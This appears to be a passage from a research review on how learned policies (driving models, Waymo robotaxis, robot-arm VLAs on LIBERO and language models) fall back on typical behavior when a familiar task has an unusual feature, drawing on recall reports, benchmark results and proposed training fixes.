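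These runs rule out open-loop scoring as the cause of the failure, and the matched controls show that the stopped vehicle caused the collisions. The collisions are also unlikely to be the result of a reasonable gamble, because the stopped vehicle was in plain view. But every hazard in the study was synthetic to some degree. Even in the stricter test, the researchers changed the lead vehicle's motion and reconstructed the camera images.

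The test could hardly have used real recordings, because Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames that passed a strict filter for a moving car still approaching a stationary obstacle in its lane at speed. In the 273 ordinary scenes, Alpamayo's plans entered an object's space only 2.5 percent of the time, so a test on scenes like these would have made Alpamayo look much safer.

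Ego history may not be the only cause of such crashes. VaVAM, another driving policy, predicts paths from video without receiving the car's speed as a separate input. In closed-loop runs, it collided on the same scenes and at the same rate as Alpamayo, and it left the road in most of them. VaVAM could still estimate its speed from the video, and the two policies differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the speed input.

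### Driving with degraded images

In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, He, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked how much another policy, Impromptu-VLA, depends on its camera. When they removed the image and left only a text prompt with the car's current and recent motion, the average distance between the predicted and recorded paths on nuScenes rose by just 7.1 percent, from 0.311 to 0.333 meters. This resembles the earlier result that VAD kept a fairly low error with blank images.

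They then ran the policy in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that tests whether a car avoids collisions. Without images, the safety score fell by 14.6 percent, twice the relative change in the open-loop error. In one example, the car slowed for a stationary vehicle when it had images but kept going without them. An open-loop test can therefore understate how much a policy relies on its camera.

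But the policy collided in 76.6 percent of scenarios even with normal images, and in 79.3 percent without any. A policy that seldom avoids hazards can't get much worse without images, so the small difference doesn't show whether it failed to detect the hazards or detected them and drove on.

When the researchers cut image resolution by 90 percent, the policy collided in 85.0 percent of scenarios, more than it did with no image. When they shuffled large blocks of the network's visual signals, the collision rate fell to 73.1 percent. They suggest that the scrambled scene may have made the policy more cautious. A policy that simply reverted to cruising would not be expected to improve, though the differences are modest and come from a single model.

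### When the plan ignores the stated reason

Some driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) describe a hazard in words and then fail to avoid it. In one simulated test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped car sideways across the lane, 8 meters ahead of Alpamayo. The share of its written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters. Rotating the car also changed the camera images, so they also swapped the explanations on 120 real clips without changing the images. Swapping the explanations affected the planned movement along the road less than any other change they tried.

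Senna, a driving model that outputs decisions such as "decelerate" instead of a path, showed a similar mismatch. Its decision was to slow down or stop in 12 percent of scenes whether or not a stopped vehicle was ahead, even though its output often mentioned the vehicle. Changing the speed given in the prompt did affect how often it braked.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared understanding and planning across ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as which objects are affecting the car now, which could soon start to, and which are irrelevant. A pedestrian waiting by a crosswalk might have no effect yet, but would if they stepped into the road.

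The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8 percent for random guessing. Four driving VLAs did worse than guessing, partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Many driving models may therefore fail to recognize which objects matter, even when they can detect them. This failure could explain poor behavior in rare situations without any fallback on typical behavior, and a simple detection test would miss it.

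In another of the benchmark's tests, models read a description of a change to the scene, such as a red light instead of a green one, and plan a new path. Because the prompt states the change, a failure to perceive it can't explain an unchanged plan. Some models still planned roughly the same path as for the original scene, as expected if they fall back on typical behavior. Others swerved wildly, which fits erratic output, and others defaulted to stopping. UniDrive-VLA was the most accurate on the original scenes, with an average error of 0.68 meters, but its error rose to 2.90 meters on questions about what the car should do next after the change.

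An important weakness of this test is that the camera images still show the original scene. A policy that receives a picture of a green light and a sentence about a red one has some reason to rely on the picture, especially if its training never included such conflicts. The benchmark also scores each plan by its distance from a single reference path, which language models helped to generate, so a different but equally safe response can count as an error. The same problem arises when plans are scored by their distance from a recording.

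Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's accuracy on the questions and its path error on the original scenes. With only 13 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible. The correlation also compares different models, so it doesn't show whether a given model plans better in scenes where it answers the questions correctly.

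## Robotaxi failures in unusual road situations

Robotaxis encounter hazards that no researcher chose or edited. When a robotaxi operator in the United States finds a safety defect, it must file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report gives the company's own account of what went wrong. The recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive, so the cars rarely go out of service. Waymo filed at least five recall reports between December 2025 and November 2026. The two latest covered what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

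### Driving into closed lanes

In April and May 2026, Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times. In Phoenix, they passed signs announcing a closed ramp once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the danger as driving "at speed" through the zones. Following the route and keeping up with traffic is normal on an open freeway, but the signs and cones should have overridden that behavior.

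The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

Waymo suspended freeway driving and changed the software to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on June 25.

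The problem returned in the fall. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on that last day to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three more cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents. It is keeping its driverless cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

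California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix and Miami. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

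One of the incidents behind the ban involved a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back, for example while a crew clears debris. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by one as a newcomer to California but still slowing down and staying behind the police. The Waymo tried to pass, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. Drivers ordinarily overtake slow vehicles, but they don't ordinarily use the shoulder, so the car did not simply do what drivers usually do on a freeway.

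### Moving off too early

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing, drivers must stay stopped until the lights go off. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for buses, then drove on too soon. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. This design did not cause the problem until a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software then sometimes wrongly classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations for this behavior and no collisions.

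The stakes were still high. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the school district in Austin, Texas, described a Waymo passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

By November 17, 2025, Waymo had updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations under examination happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Either the update did not fully correct the fault or something else caused the cars to pass buses.

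In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily hid the officer, and the car was in a collision. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. A car should follow the traffic lights and the usual right of way when no officer is present, but a human driver would remember that this officer was still there behind the obstruction. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall.

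### Floods, and the trouble with stopping

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. A driver would normally treat a puddle that way, but deep water can make a car lose control. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a higher risk of flooding.

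In November, a flood in San Francisco exposed the opposite problem. Water spouting from manholes covered two lanes of Oak Street. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). *Waymo Pauses Service In San Francisco After Robotaxis Get Stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams that day. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's online registry of incidents, reports that another was disabled at a different intersection.

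Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but it did not pause service until about 11 a.m. For the next storm, it agreed to pause service in San Francisco before the rain began (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

Power outages can also leave robotaxis stopped in the road. When a traffic light goes dark, drivers can't follow the signal as usual, and in California they must treat the intersection as an all-way stop. A photograph in Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* shows a Waymo stopped in the road during an outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The photograph doesn't show why the car stopped or how long it stayed there.

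The cars in the closed lanes and the April flood kept driving by default, while the car on Oak Street stopped. Neither default is safe everywhere. Stopping is correct behind a stopped school bus, but on Oak Street it held up traffic, and in a worse flood it could have delayed an ambulance or left passengers in rising water. A car that stops in a live freeway lane because it is unsure about some cones could be hit from behind. In the documented cases, though, stopping mostly caused congestion, and the more serious dangers are still hypothetical.

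Strengthening a robotaxi's default to stop or its default to keep driving can reduce one danger but increase another. If Waymo made its cars stop for any water that might be too deep, fewer would drive into floods, but more would block streets that other drivers could safely use. Waymo can avoid this choice by pausing service before a storm or keeping its cars off freeways, but neither measure makes the cars better at handling the hazard.

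### What the incidents reveal about learned policies

A robotaxi relies on more than a single policy cloned from human driving. Waymo's recall reports mention maps, weather controls, predictions of other road users' behavior, designed rules about priority vehicles, and remote assistance. A fault in any of these could make a car carry on as usual, for example by driving into a closed lane. From the outside, this would look like a policy copying what drivers almost always do there.

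The school-bus recall is the best example of why it is risky to infer the cause from the behavior. According to Waymo, the cars moved because a rule about keeping out of the way received a bad prediction. An observer might reasonably have guessed that the policy was treating the bus like a parked truck, which drivers pass every day. The timing supports Waymo's account, because if the training data had contained too few school buses, the behavior should not have appeared suddenly with one software release, unless that release also involved retraining.

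The prediction software could still have fallen back on typical behavior. Most vehicles that stop in traffic soon move again, so a learned predictor might have expected the bus to pull away, and the car might have moved to let it through. Even then, the decision to drive on would have come from the rule about priority vehicles. The recall report does not establish whether the predictor fell back in this way.

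The construction-zone report is even less definite about the cause. It says the May entries happened because the robotaxis put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Either failure could happen in a system that never learned to imitate ordinary drivers.

Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day, which is some evidence against purely erratic output, since random errors would be unlikely to cluster like that. But the cars shared software and may have shared a map that wrongly marked a lane as open, so several other explanations fit the cluster as well as falling back on typical behavior does.

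Rarity also probably doesn't explain these failures. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* (2026) calls construction zones "a daily feature of American freeways". Waymo has driven so many miles that its training data probably includes plenty of them, though a particular arrangement of cones or a ramp that closes only at certain times could still be rare.

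The April flood fits the fallback hypothesis better, because the car detected the hazard but responded too weakly. Similarly, in tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 often braked for an obstacle but too late. However, a hand-written rule to slow down for water could have produced the same result in the flood. Driving on might also have been reasonable, since the defect affected only higher-speed roads, where stopping is riskier.

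Some of Waymo's earlier recalls had causes that an outside observer might also have mistaken for the software falling back on its usual driving. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) mentions one recall over inaccurate predictions of how a towed vehicle would move and another over the software's response to poles.

To test for fallback to typical behavior, Waymo could replay its logs in simulation and make one change at a time, removing the cones from a closed lane, correcting the map, or correcting the predictions. If the car still entered the lane when the software had correctly identified the closure and there was no competing hazard, fallback would be much more plausible. Recall reports do not contain this kind of evidence.

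### How rare failures compare with the overall crash rate

Waymo reports much lower crash rates than human drivers. In June 2026, the company said its cars had driven more than 170 million autonomous miles with 13 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, a reduction of about 92 percent. Potter reports that by November it was citing reductions of 95 percent for serious crashes and 82 percent for crashes causing any injury. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), Waymo claimed a twelvefold reduction in injury crashes involving pedestrians.

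Waymo computed all these figures and has an interest in the result, but the differences are large enough that a considerable error would not eliminate them. If the true rate of injury crashes were twice what Waymo's comparison implies, it would still be 64 percent below the human rate.

Robotaxis can have a low average crash rate and still perform very poorly in rare situations. Suppose, using invented crash rates, that they crash 95 percent less often than people in ordinary driving, but 100 times as often in the 0.03 percent of miles that Xu and colleagues found to be unusual. If the human rate is 1 per unit of distance in both conditions, the robotaxi rate is 0.9997 × 0.05 + 0.0003 × 100, or about 0.08. Overall, the robotaxis would still crash 92 percent less often than people, so the average can't show how a car handles a flood or a closed lane.

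Crash rates also leave out failures that don't cause a crash. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the fall added to Waymo's crash count, although construction workers may have been at risk. Some serious cases, however, involve familiar hazards, such as a child near a school. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Federal investigators are still examining that collision.

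Safety comparisons with human drivers also depend on which miles are counted. When Waymo pauses its service for a storm, its cars drive no miles in it, while many human drivers stay on the road. Pausing makes the service safer, but a comparison that doesn't adjust for weather will attribute some of that safety to the driving software.

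## Robot arms that repeat familiar movements when the task changes

Researchers can change one detail of a robot arm's task at a time and run hundreds of tests, because mistakes such as putting the wrong can in a basket do little harm. Many of them use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations per task. It has four suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the arm puts a named grocery item in a basket. In the Spatial suite, it picks up a bowl from different places. The Long suite requires longer sequences of actions. The tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so a policy can distinguish them only by the instruction. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed in more than 90 percent of LIBERO runs.

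### Grasping at an object that is gone

A high score on LIBERO is weak evidence that a policy can adapt. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks, with the objects shifted too little for a person to notice. They made larger changes to a task in which the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on the empty space where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made almost the same movement as before.

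They also moved objects by increasing distances. Two widely used VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, never succeeded once the shift exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units. π0.5, a successor to π0, still succeeded sometimes at shifts of up to about 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the policies had memorized movements and layouts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, found that the success of 17 policies still fell by 25 to 42 percentage points when conditions changed before a run, but it says that observations like the ones above do not by themselves establish memorization. That caution seems right, because with the bottle gone, no movement could succeed, and no demonstration had shown an arm staying still. Also, if a scene has only ever had one task, that task is a sensible guess when the instruction is gibberish.

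A fairer test gives the policy a different task that it could carry out. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the instruction to name another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell to nearly zero, and the arms usually picked up the original object. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well in the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the real one. The policies did use camera input, though, since success fell to almost zero when the researchers blacked out every camera.

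Some of the largest drops in success in the same study don't fit the fallback hypothesis. π0's success rate fell from 94.2 to 70.4 percent when the researchers added distracting objects or moved the target, but to 15.8 percent when they moved the camera. Moving the camera doesn't change where the arm should go, so unfamiliar images can evidently sharply reduce a policy's success rate on their own.

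### The instruction picks the movement

Chen and colleagues, who separated nuisance changes from counterfactual ones, had to fix the LIBERO-PRO benchmark before using it. Its released code wrote each new instruction into a task file, but it read the old instruction from the file's name and gave that to the policy. The simulator scored the run against the new task, so even a policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. The same fault made policies look better than they were at handling reworded instructions, because they never received the new wording. It did not affect tests that only moved objects.

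With the fault corrected, π0.5 had these success rates, in percent, over 500 runs each:

| Suite | Original task | Reworded instruction | New object appearance | Swapped positions | New target or goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

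The low scores on the right don't mean the tasks were impossible. On the Object suite with new targets, a hand-written program with access to exact object positions succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, while π0.5 succeeded in 11 percent.

π0.5 followed familiar behavior in 264 (69 percent) of the 381 labeled runs described earlier. It repeated the original task in 200 of those runs, carried out another task from training in 59, and joined pieces of different tasks in 5. The 69 percent figure depends on the mix of tests, since the rate ranged from 52 percent in the Spatial suite to 88 percent in the Long suite.

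When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of a Goal instruction at once, π0.5 carried out a different demonstrated task in 21 of 30 runs. These switches are evidence that it was responding to language, because a policy that ignored the instruction would not be expected to switch.

These labels involve some judgment. A second person independently labeled 117 of the runs and agreed with the first on whether the behavior was familiar in 91 percent of them. GR00T-N1.7, a VLA with a different design, followed familiar behavior in 73 percent of the same tests. It collapsed without a coherent movement in 13 percent, compared with 4 percent for π0.5. Most of these collapses were in the Goal suite.

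π0.5 was also using its cameras. When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimeters, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they exchanged the target with another object, the arm usually went for whatever now stood in the target's old place. When they did both, it chose the wrong object in all nine runs, then tracked that object to its shifted position. This differs from the diffusion policy that worked like a lookup table, which replayed a stored movement even when the cup was elsewhere.

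Chen and colleagues call the failure instruction-action binding. The policy selects a familiar movement based on the instruction and uses the camera images to guide it, but does not combine the two to decide which movement the task requires.

At every step, they also replaced the internal signals that π0.5's action generator reads with signals computed from another task. The arm finished nearer to the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of 200 when they left the signals alone. These signals therefore influence where the arm goes, but the arm never completed the other task. The replacement signals carried information from both that task's camera images and its instruction, so the experiment can't show which of the two redirected the arm.

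### Why the data cannot tell looking from recalling

The explanation that Chen and colleagues propose starts from how predictable the demonstrations are. Let *T* be the task, *ℓ* the instruction and *s* the scene. The conditional entropy *H*(*T*|*ℓ*) is the average uncertainty about the task that remains once the instruction is known:

*H*(*T*|*ℓ*) = −Σ *p*(*ℓ*, *T*) log *p*(*T*|*ℓ*)

If each instruction always goes with one task, the entropy is zero. If every instruction covered two equally common tasks, it would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. In LIBERO's training data,

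*H*(*T*|*ℓ*) ≈ 0 and, outside the Goal suite, *H*(*T*|*s*) ≈ 0.

In words, the instruction alone nearly always identifies the task, and so does the scene in three of the four suites. The demonstrations of each task also follow nearly the same path. Two very different policies can therefore fit the data:

- A policy that looks finds the named object in the current scene and reaches for it.
- A policy that recalls finds the most similar training instruction and performs the movement that went with it.

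If the soup was on the left in every demonstration, both policies reach left and have the same training loss, and they behave differently only when someone moves the soup.

When the instruction alone determines the movement in the demonstrations, π0.5's training objective does not favor a policy that also uses the scene over one that ignores it. π0.5 learns by flow matching, which turns noise into a movement and penalizes squared error. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average over the demonstrations that match the input, and adding the scene to the input does not change that average.

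As expected, more data of the same kind didn't help either. Chen and colleagues trained policies on 25, 50 and 100 percent of the demonstrations. In every suite, success with swapped positions or new targets stayed at least 34 points below success on the original tasks. Reinforcement learning on the original tasks also changed the standard policy's scores on these tests by at most 4 points. Both experiments used one training run per condition.

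The argument shows that the data permit recall, but not that training must produce it. *APT* (2026) offers a reason why training might prefer a shortcut, for the related case of a policy that acts on the scene and ignores the instruction. Suppose the images *v* leave at most *ε* of uncertainty about the instruction, so that *H*(*ℓ*|*v*) ≤ *ε*. The lowest loss a vision-only policy can reach then exceeds the lowest loss of a policy with both inputs by at most *ε*:

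*L*(vision only) ≤ *L*(vision and language) + *ε*

If *ε* is 0.05 nats, a policy can ignore every instruction and lose at most 0.05 nats. This bound is a theorem. *APT* gives a plausible but unproven argument that training drifts toward the vision-only policy because that policy is simpler.

### Scene or instruction

Chen and colleagues say that the instruction triggers recall, while *APT* and *LangForce* attribute it to the scene. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA without any instructions and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. It succeeded in 44.6 percent of runs, compared with 47.8 percent for a version that received instructions.

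In the same experiment on LIBERO, the policy succeeded without instructions in 90.2 percent of Spatial runs, 99.6 percent of Object runs and 86.0 percent of Long runs. But in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, it succeeded in 9.8 percent of runs without instructions, compared with 97.4 percent with them. Guessing among the ten tasks would produce about the same success rate as running without instructions.

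These results show that a policy can do well on most of these tasks without language. But the vision-only policy never received instructions, so its success doesn't show that a policy trained with instructions ignores them.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared six vision-language-action models (VLAs) on tests that can distinguish the two accounts. They first swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. Five of the six closed the gripper at the object's old position in 796 of 800 runs. The sixth, π0.5, did so in 121 of 200 runs and found the moved object in 42. This result fits both accounts, because the scene and the instruction both point to the old position.

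They then left a familiar scene as it was and asked for a different object in it. That object had its own training scenes, in which it stood somewhere else. A policy that recalls from the scene should go to the place used in the scene's original task. A policy that recalls from the instruction should go to where the requested object stood in its own training scenes. The table shows where the gripper first closed:

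| Policy | Runs | Place used in the scene's original task | Requested object's training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

In the remaining runs, the gripper closed elsewhere. Three policies mostly followed the scene and the three π models mostly followed the instruction, so each account holds for some policies. A policy could have learned either shortcut from the training data. The comparison covers only five tasks from one suite, but the difference between the two groups is too large to be chance.

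Policies that make the same mistake can differ in whether they locate the object. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weight that a network gives to one part of its input when processing another. In π0.5, attention from an object's name to the part of the image showing the object was 6.4 times the image average, even after the object had moved. In π0, it was near the average. π0 may therefore have failed to locate the object, whereas the cuts described earlier showed that π0.5 located it but a direct route from the instruction overrode that information. The difference was present before the policies were trained on LIBERO, which suggests that earlier training contributed to it.

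Which remedy to try depends on which shortcut the policy uses. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) proposes "task scrubbing", a training penalty that makes a network's visual signals worse at predicting the task, so that the policy has to use the instruction. This addresses the scene shortcut but could leave the instruction shortcut unchanged or strengthen it. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues provides tentative evidence of this trade-off. When the instruction changed, the policy from *APT*, which was designed to follow new instructions better, reached the requested object in 50.1 percent of runs, compared with 44.6 percent for π0.5. When objects moved, it reached them in 54.9 percent of runs, compared with 62.6 percent for π0.5.

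### Teaching the same instruction in different scenes

If the problem is that each instruction goes with one movement, a developer can add demonstrations in which it goes with several. Chen and colleagues call their version Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT). In simulation, it works as follows:

1. Take a demonstration, mirror its scene or shift some of the objects, and transform the gripper's path to match.
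2. Replay the new path in the new scene, and keep it only if it completes the task.
3. Train on the original and its counterpart in the same update, adding their ordinary imitation losses: *L*(*s*, *ℓ*, *a*) + *L*(*s*′, *ℓ*, *a*′).

Here *a* and *a*′ are the movements that the same instruction requires in scenes *s* and *s*′. A policy that repeats one movement for each instruction can no longer fit both.

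When object positions were swapped, π0.5 averaged 59 percent success with ECT, up from 36 percent when trained the same way on the original demonstrations. Success with new targets rose from 21 to 28 percent. None of the swapped test layouts closely matched a layout that ECT had added. Most of the improvement with swapped positions came from the new demonstrations. Training on both members of a pair in the same update added 2 to 5 percentage points in three suites and nothing in the fourth.

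The researchers also tested ECT on a real arm that put objects in a box. Each policy trained on 400 demonstrations. The standard policy, trained on one layout, succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. ECT, trained on four layouts, succeeded in 35 of 40. A policy trained on the four layouts without paired updates succeeded in 30 of 40, so varied data again accounted for most of the improvement. Any new layout changes where the arm must reach, so this experiment can't distinguish the effect predicted by ECT's theory from the general benefit of showing a robot more positions. In the original layout, success fell slightly, from 40 of 40 to 37 of 40.

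In an early version of ECT, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object suite's scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 percent. They argue that the policy could no longer rely on the instruction alone and could not distinguish the two scenes from the image. Mirroring from left to right, which moved the landmarks, kept success at 93 percent. But visible differences were not enough for the policy to handle swapped positions. Its success on those tasks was 1 percent after training on the Object suite alone with left-to-right mirroring, and rose substantially only when it trained on all four suites.

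ECT made the policy more responsive to new destinations than to new objects. When a Spatial instruction named a new destination, the standard policy still put the bowl in the original place in 29 of 30 runs, while the ECT policy did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a new object, both policies usually still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data named the same bowl, so a policy could fit that data without using the object's name.

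### From groceries to hazards

These tests rule out several explanations for failure that are hard to exclude in a road accident. The object was in view, a correct movement existed, and π0.5's network had often located the target, yet the arm still made a familiar movement toward the wrong place. Nothing in the training objective would make an arm handle a pan of hot oil more carefully than a can of soup, so the same failure should be possible with the oil if the demonstrations were equally narrow.

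The studies do not establish how often this would happen. LIBERO has the same number of demonstrations for every task, so it has no long tail of rare events. Policies tested on it tended to fall back on the nearest familiar task, which may not be the most common action overall. The studies also fine-tuned their policies on small sets of similar tasks, and Chen and colleagues did not test general-purpose policies without that fine-tuning.

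The theory of instruction-action binding does not transfer directly to driving. The command "go straight" is in effect while the car cruises, brakes and waits at lights, so it leaves a lot of uncertainty about what the car should do. The car's recent motion is a better candidate for the role that the instruction plays in LIBERO. The same reasoning then leads to the copycat problem. If recent motion leaves at most *ε* of uncertainty about the next action, a policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions can ignore the cameras and come within *ε* of the lowest possible loss.

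Many hazards also require the policy to stop, but in nearly all of these tests the right response is to reach somewhere else. The test with the removed bottle comes closest to requiring a stop, but no demonstration showed the arm waiting, and waiting would not have counted as success. A failure detector that checks for jerky or hesitant motion could also miss a smooth reach toward the wrong place.

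*LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes one test that more closely resembles a hazard, in which an obstacle blocks the arm's path from the start or partway through the movement. π0.5 succeeded in 19.8 percent of these runs, and four other policies did worse. The researchers then trained π0.5 on changed conditions, including blocked paths, with ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks. Its success rate with obstacles rose to 96.3 percent, so a lack of suitable examples probably explains most of the original failures. The same training raised the success rate with an altered camera only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent. The test obstacles were the same kind as those in training, so the result does not show how the arm would respond to a person's hand.

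## Language models and agents when a familiar task has an unusual feature

Language models are learned policies too. Given text, they choose what to write next or, when they work as agents, which software tool to use. Developers first train them to imitate a huge body of writing, then tune them on people's ratings of their answers and on tasks with checkable results. Changing a word or two can make a familiar problem unfamiliar, so counterfactual tests are even easier to run on language models than on robot arms.

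### How preference tuning can favor the typical answer

In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and a model trained on their choices supplies the reward for further training. This further training usually includes the KL penalty described earlier, weighted by *β*. The penalty keeps the relative probability of equally rewarded answers the same as in the reference model.

That stops being true if raters like familiar text for its own sake. Let *q*(*y*) be the quality of an answer *y*, and let *α* measure how strongly raters favor text to which the reference model gives a high probability:

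*R*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + *α* log *π*ref(*y*)

Putting this reward into the formula for the tuned model's target distribution gives

*π*\*(*y*) ∝ *π*ref(*y*)ᵞ × exp(*q*(*y*)/*β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

If *α* is positive, then *γ* is greater than 1, so tuning moves probability from unusual answers to typical ones even when the answers are equally good.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and estimates *α* from human ratings of equally correct answers. The estimates are about 0.6. If *β* is 0.1, *γ* is 7. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. Tuning raises the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.5⁷, or about 17, so the first answer gets 94 percent.

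Suppose the reference model gives the familiar answer 99 times the probability of the one that fits the changed problem. By the same formula, the fitting answer must be better by (*α* + *β*) ln 99, or about 3.2 units of reward, for the tuned model to give both answers equal probability. Without the raters' bias, *β* ln 99, or 0.46, would be enough. Tuning can therefore still teach the right answer, but only if raters notice that it is better, and a rater who skims a familiar-looking question may also miss the changed word.

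This could plausibly cause fallback, but the evidence for it comes from ordinary text, where the main drawback is less variety. Familiar wording is also often clearer, so part of *α* may reflect real quality. A model may also prefer the typical answer before any preference tuning, simply because it has seen that answer so often.

### Riddles with the trick removed

In a traditional riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The usual answer is that Friday is the horse's name. If the riddle is changed so that he rides out on Monday, it needs no trick answer, because Monday is three days after Friday.

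Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, made 30 such pairs. They gave each question ten times to nine language models and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 people, each of whom answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people, for the average model and for four of the models:

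| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, which people find easier. In 90.8 percent of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model looked for a trick. These results match both predictions of the fallback hypothesis.

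People also had a default. When they got a genuine riddle wrong, they had most often taken it literally. Taking a riddle literally suits the altered ones, so part of the difference between people and models comes from which default the test penalizes. But people also changed their approach more between the two kinds of riddle. They looked for a trick in 63.3 percent of genuine riddles and 11.6 percent of altered ones, compared with 82.7 and 49.7 percent for the models.

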